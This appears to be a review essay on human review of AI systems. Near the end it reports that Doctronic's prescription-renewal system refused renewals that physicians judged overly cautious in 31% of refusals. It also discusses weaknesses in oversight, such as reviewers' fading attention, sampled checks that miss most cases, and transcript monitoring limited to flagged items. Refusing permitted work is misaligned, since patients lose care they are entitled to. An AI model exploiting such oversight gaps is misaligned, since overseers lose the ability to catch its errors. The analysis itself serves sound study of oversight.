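In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) later tried to teach people the strategy behind active learning. Participants had to choose the test that would best narrow down the location of a fault in an electrical circuit, ideally by ruling out half the possibilities. A program learned the strategy as a set of logical rules, and language models turned the rules into plain English. Of 144 participants, 62 read these explanations, 42 read short ones by an expert, and 40 read none. All then solved problems about circuits, blocked water pipes and searching an ordered list.

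The type of explanation made no significant difference on any of the three kinds of problem. In an exploratory analysis of the 56 people who had started well, the expert's explanations improved performance on circuits, but the language models' explanations did not. Three language models, two of which had also written explanations for the study, rated the generated explanations above hand-written templates from earlier studies, apparently because of detail that didn't help learners. The study used models from early 2025 or before, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models may write better explanations, but a high rating from an AI judge would not be enough to show that.

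A fixed lesson also can't respond to what a student has misunderstood. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni therefore add tests to a curriculum that teaches people how an AI system behaves, and use the results to adjust what comes next. This is like the review step, except that the person's understanding is checked instead of the AI system's.

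### From human learners to models

The sorting experiment doesn't show that learning to merge first would help a neural network. Ai and colleagues explain the benefit by counting possible solutions. Someone who knows how to merge can describe sorting with three rules built from eight basic operations, so there are roughly 8³ = 512 combinations to search. Someone who doesn't needs five rules built from six operations, or roughly 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations. This argument should apply to any learner that stores merging as a reusable part, including the program that learned the rules. A network trained by gradient descent may not store it that way. When Mordig and colleagues trained language models on problems built from smaller steps, ordering the problems from easy to hard brought no consistent gain.

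People also bring years of experience to a task and tire quickly. The participants had only four sorting problems to practise on, while a model may see millions of examples. Researchers can use results from people to choose which orders to try on a model, but they have to train the model to find out whether those orders work.

The same experiments apply more directly to the human side of the loop. A nurse who reads a summary of her classifier is also learning, and she has to understand it well enough to choose the next example. The 2025 study suggests that an explanation can look excellent and still not help her make that choice.

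### The missing comparisons

None of the experiments on teaching models tests the whole loop with real people.

| Experiment | What varied | What each person had | Did a model learn from people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Views of the model's predictions | 20 minutes per task | No |
| Ghai and colleagues | Predictions and reasons | 20 questions per model | Yes, from their labels |
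| Popordanoska and colleagues | How the next example was chosen | No human participants | No |
| Merker and colleagues | Guidance before demonstrations | Three demonstrations per task | Yes |

Only Song and colleagues limited people's time, and they didn't retrain the model. Fixing the number of answers instead doesn't account for the time people spend reading explanations. Taneja and colleagues describe the aim of machine teaching as minimizing the learner's error plus η times the teaching effort, where η is the weight given to that effort. Suppose explanations reduce the error from 20% to 17% but lengthen the teaching from 30 minutes to 45. They are worth using only if the clinic would spend more than five minutes of the nurse's time to reduce the error by one percentage point.

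Several narrower comparisons are also missing:

- explanatory guided learning with human teachers, compared with active learning and random examples;
- explainable active learning in which the model learns from people's objections to its reasons, compared with labels alone;
- explanation-directed demonstrations when the robot sometimes names the wrong feature;
- the teacher's examples in her chosen order, compared with the same examples shuffled, to separate her choice of examples from their order.

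The most important missing experiment would vary explanation, feedback and curriculum together while giving every teacher the same hour, including time spent reading explanations, searching for examples and waiting for the model to retrain. Each teacher would either see the model's reasons or not, either choose the next examples or receive random ones, and either judge the model's new outputs after each round or not, which makes eight conditions. The three parts need to be tested together because they may interfere with one another. For example, an explanation that anchors a teacher on the model's view could make her choose worse examples. With 12 people per condition, as in Ghai and colleagues' study, the experiment would need 96 teachers and would probably still detect only large effects.

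## Whether human review improves decisions after deployment

The clinic's classifier will still make mistakes when it sorts live messages, however well the nurse teaches it, so the clinic may ask her to review its decisions. Reviewing takes time she could spend with patients, so it is worthwhile only if it improves the decisions.

The best outcome is complementary performance, or synergy, in which a nurse and the model together do better than either alone. A weaker result is augmentation, in which the pair does better than the nurse alone. A clinic that could let the model decide by itself needs complementary performance, because a pair that does better than the nurse may still do worse than the model.

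Suppose the model sorts 100 messages into urgent and routine and gets 90 right. The nurse, who would get 85 right by herself, changes 12 of its answers. With only two categories, each change either fixes an error or introduces one, so the final number of correct answers is 90 plus the errors she fixes minus the errors she introduces.

| Errors repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Final number correct | Result |
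|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 98 | The best possible, since the model made only ten errors |
| 7 | 5 | 92 | Complementary performance |
| 6 | 6 | 90 | No gain over the model |
| 4 | 8 | 86 | Better than the nurse alone, worse than the model |
| 1 | 11 | 80 | Worse than both, and about what random changes would give |

The review raises accuracy only if more than half of the changes are repairs. Accuracy gives every error the same weight, but this clinic has decided that a missed emergency is worse than ten false alarms. If the nurse's four repairs in the fourth row all corrected missed emergencies, and her eight mistakes all introduced false alarms, the review was well worth doing even though accuracy fell.

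### The average result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) higher than people working alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better partner (g) |
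|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (not significantly different from zero) |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |

Two tasks in the analysis illustrate the last two rows. The AI alone was right 73% of the time on both. People identified 81% of bird photographs correctly on their own and 90% with the AI. When detecting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% with the AI, which was less accurate than the AI alone. In over 95% of the systems analyzed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

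In October 2026, the same researchers repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find peer-reviewed experiments and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the results could also be compared with the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35. The researchers checked 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong, but the pattern matches the earlier analysis, which covered almost entirely different studies.

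People and AI together did better in experiments where each handled different parts of the task. The comparison is between separate experiments, so other differences between them could explain the result. Still, it suggests that having a person recheck a complete decision may be a poor way to combine the two.

### Physicians with a language model

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with a language model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so most of its advantage was lost when physicians made the decisions.

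A trial published in April 2026 had a better result. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with scans. Radiologists who saw the model's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. A diagnosis without reasoning raised accuracy by 5.0 points and a ranked list of five diagnoses by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. These figures measure augmentation, the improvement over radiologists working without AI. The model's own accuracy, 80% when it reasoned step by step, is a harder target.

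The benefit may also depend on the physician's experience. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (October 2025) reports that a model's suggestions improved diagnosis by less experienced physicians but not by specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the improvement.

The 2024 trial and the radiology trial both used GPT-4, which is several generations old. A current model would probably give better advice, but the physician and model together would then have to outperform a stronger model alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomized trials have used written cases. In a real consultation, the physician is still gathering information when the advice arrives.

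### Reviewers who caught the errors

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a program's advice even when available information indicates that it is wrong. A nurse may overlook an emergency because the program did not flag it, or telephone a patient at midnight because the program flagged a routine prescription renewal as urgent. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to ignore a program's advice after seeing it make mistakes.

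*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, as a rare chance to study automation bias in real decisions. Staff on a child-welfare hotline there decide which reports to investigate. From August 2016, a program gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 based on public records. It also labelled some high-risk reports as mandatory investigations, which staff could decline only with a supervisor's approval. The fault miscalculated some of the program's inputs, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score.

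Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the rest. The extra investigations seem justified. After investigating, the agency provided services in more than half of the underrated cases, compared with 15% of the others. Staff were less successful at correcting for scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory, and 57% of those given the label by mistake.

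De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could hear the caller's account, look up the original records and draw on experience from before the program existed. The fault was unusually easy to catch because the correct information was in a database that staff could open. If a model draws a bad conclusion from correct data, a reviewer has no such record to check. The study did not test how the program would have done alone, so it is evidence that reviewers can catch errors but not that they achieved complementary performance.

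Physicians do not always copy a model's advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial from January 2026 in which an analysis found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians whose patients had used the chatbot and those of other physicians. This is evidence that the physicians did not copy the advice wholesale, but because the advice had so little visible effect, the trial is a weak test of how physicians respond to bad advice.

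### Explanations for the reviewer

A reviewer who sees a program's reasons might spot the bad ones, but the early studies that seemed to confirm this had a weakness. The AI in them was usually much better at the task than the people, as Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. Anything that made people accept more of the AI's advice would therefore have raised their accuracy, whether or not they understood the advice. In one study, people alone detected 51% of fake reviews, the AI 87%, and people with explained advice 75%. *AutoAnalysis* also found larger gains over people alone when the AI gave explanations, but that finding has the same weakness.

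Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, and recruited 1,626 online workers. In one task, the workers judged whether beer reviews were positive. Workers alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. When the AI displayed its confidence, they reached 89% together, which is called complementary performance because the team did better than either alone. Adding highlights to the words behind the AI's answer did not raise accuracy, which was 88%. On beer reviews and law-school admission questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out.

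Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that it is partly a choice, because people check advice only when checking is worth the effort. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the right exit from a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and some participants also saw its route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

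Highlighting reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which take a lot of work to solve by hand, but made no clear difference in smaller ones. Written directions such as "left, left, up", which take longer to follow than highlighting, were no better than no explanation. Over-reliance also fell when correct answers earned more money.

A route through a maze is an unusually good explanation because anyone can check it without trusting the AI. At the clinic, the program could give the nurse a reason that is almost as easy to check by quoting "my left arm has gone heavy" when it marks a message as urgent. But no quotation can prove that a message contains nothing urgent, so she has to read the whole message to check a "routine" label. Explanations therefore save her the least effort in catching the most serious errors, which are urgent messages labeled "routine".

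Sources also give people a way to check an answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult factual questions and showed them a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. The last column of the table assumes that people would behave the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time.

| Shown with the model's answer | People correct when the model was right | People correct when the model was wrong | Expected with a 90% accurate model |
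|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 63% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 72% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 69% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 74% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, while sources helped them accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Sources alone were best at helping people reject wrong answers, but on these figures they give the best overall result only if the model is right less than about 57% of the time. With a 90% accurate model, people would do better by accepting every answer than by using any of these displays. The sources in the experiment were real and mostly relevant, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one.

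The radiology trial suggests that the form of an explanation matters too. When the model's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw a ranked list repeated that error in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Those who saw only a diagnosis repeated it in 25% to 31% of cases, and those who saw step-by-step reasoning did so in 30%, so the reasoning did not help them reject more errors than a diagnosis alone. Part of the reasoning's advantage may have come from the model, which was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. In cases where every version of the advice was equally right or wrong, Spitzer and colleagues found no significant benefit from the reasoning, although it still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for correctness.

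### Why review weakens as models improve

Human review can improve a mediocre model's results but worsen those of a more accurate model. In the second row of the first table, the nurse corrected 70% of the model's errors and changed 5.6% of its correct answers to wrong ones, which added two correct answers per 100. If the model improves to 99 correct answers per 100 and both rates stay the same, she will correct 0.7 errors and introduce 5.5 per 100 messages. That will leave about 94 correct answers, almost five fewer than without her review.

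In general, if the model errs with probability p, review raises accuracy only if

(share of errors caught) / (share of correct answers spoiled) > (1 − p) / p

The right-hand side is 9 when the model errs on 10% of cases and 99 when it errs on 1%. The nurse's ratio of 12.6 is above the first figure but well below the second. She can raise her ratio by changing answers only when she is very sure, but she also has to stay alert for rare errors.

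Money may not keep her alert. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, analyse a reviewer who chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1. She catches an error with probability q(e), and her effort has a cost c(e). If the clinic pays her R for every correct final answer, her expected pay per message is

R × [1 − p(1 − q(e))]

A reviewer who makes no effort still earns R(1 − p) on average, because the model is usually right. Suppose q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2 dollars. Extra effort raises her expected pay at the rate Rp and her cost at the rate e, so she stops at e = Rp. To get half of her full effort, which costs her 12.5 cents per message, the clinic has to offer R = 1/(2p) dollars.

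| Model's error rate | Pay needed per correct answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | $5 |
| 1% | $50 |
| 0.1% | $500 |

Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on measured accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as errors become rarer. This problem, called incentive collapse, affects spot checks, bonuses for a high overall score and rewards for agreeing with other reviewers.

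They propose planting errors. In a random share ρ of messages, the clinic replaces the model's answer with a wrong one and pays the nurse a bonus b if she corrects it. In the simple case, her optimal effort is then ρb, regardless of the model's own error rate. If the clinic plants errors in 5% of messages and pays a $10 bonus, she makes half of her full effort, and the bonuses average 25 cents per message.

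The theory assumes that reviewers care only about pay and effort. A nurse also cares about her patients, so her attention is unlikely to fall as far as the formula predicts. Planted errors also have drawbacks. They must resemble the model's real mistakes, or she will learn to tell them apart, and the clinic must make sure none reaches a patient. If the real error rate is 0.1%, she would also see about 50 planted errors for every real one.

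### Where to spend human attention

Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 messages, its model sorts 900 correctly, and a nurse has time to read 100 carefully. If she reviews all 1,000, each gets a tenth of the attention it needs, and she will probably catch only the obvious errors.

Deferral sends selected cases to a person and lets the model decide the rest. If the model gets 60 of the 100 messages on which it is least confident right, a nurse who gets 80 of them right raises the total number of correct decisions from 900 to 920. Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, described earlier, used deferral to achieve complementary performance. A case that is hard for the model may be just as hard for the nurse, so low confidence alone is not a sufficient reason to defer. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a method called learning to defer, in which the model takes into account both its own accuracy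 and the person's.

Deferral, like uncertainty sampling, misses mistakes that the model makes with high confidence. The other 60 errors are of this kind, so nobody reads those messages. Anthropic has people read only the highest-priority flagged transcripts, so they too can miss problems in the rest.

A random sample of 100 messages would contain only about ten errors, so the nurse would correct fewer by reviewing it than by reviewing deferred cases. But the sample can include mistakes the model made with high confidence, and the clinic can use it to estimate the model's error rate to within about six percentage points. The clinic could reasonably spend most of the nurse's time on deferred cases and the rest on a random sample. Full review makes sense when the model is new or when a single error could be disastrous.

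### Utah's prescribing pilots

In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne. According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, physicians' oversight moves from full review to sampling in three stages.

| Patients | Physician's review | Effect on a wrong prescription |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient receives it | Can stop it |
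| Up to the 500th | Checks each decision afterwards | Can correct it, perhaps after treatment has begun |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | Can correct it if it is in the sample |

The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, so most mistakes should be reversible. But the number of patients is small for detecting rare dangers. If physicians find no dangerous prescription among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. After 500 patients without one, it could still be as high as 0.6%. Both figures assume the physicians would recognize every dangerous prescription.

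An earlier Utah pilot uses a system from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It declined to renew the other 28%, and physicians considered 31% of those refusals overly cautious. Altogether, physicians disagreed with the system in about 15% of cases.

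These figures come from Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has begun an independent review. A disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the system was wrong. When the first physician had asked for more information before a renewal, a second physician usually agreed with the system. The physicians may also have agreed with the system when it was wrong, because they judged renewals from information it had gathered. If it failed to ask about a symptom, they might have had no way to know. The child-welfare staff, by contrast, had their own records.

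Doctronic plans to check 10% of cases in the next phase. A single wrong renewal would have a 90% chance of not being reviewed. A recurring fault is easier to catch. If it affects ten patients, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them is in the sample.

### Approving an agent's actions

The Doctronic results are among the few measurements of how people approve actions that an AI system proposes. Comparable figures are hard to find for software agents, which may ask a user's permission before deleting a file, sending a message or running a command.

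An approval rate alone would reveal little about whether users catch an AI agent's harmful requests. If one of an agent's 200 daily requests is harmful, a user who blocks only that one approves 99.5%, while a user who clicks "allow" every time approves 100%. A company could tell these users apart by planting harmless imitations of dangerous requests, but it would also need to count the legitimate requests that each user blocks by mistake. The test should also vary what users see, because the agent's summary of a command may omit a danger that users could notice if they saw the command itself and the files it would change.
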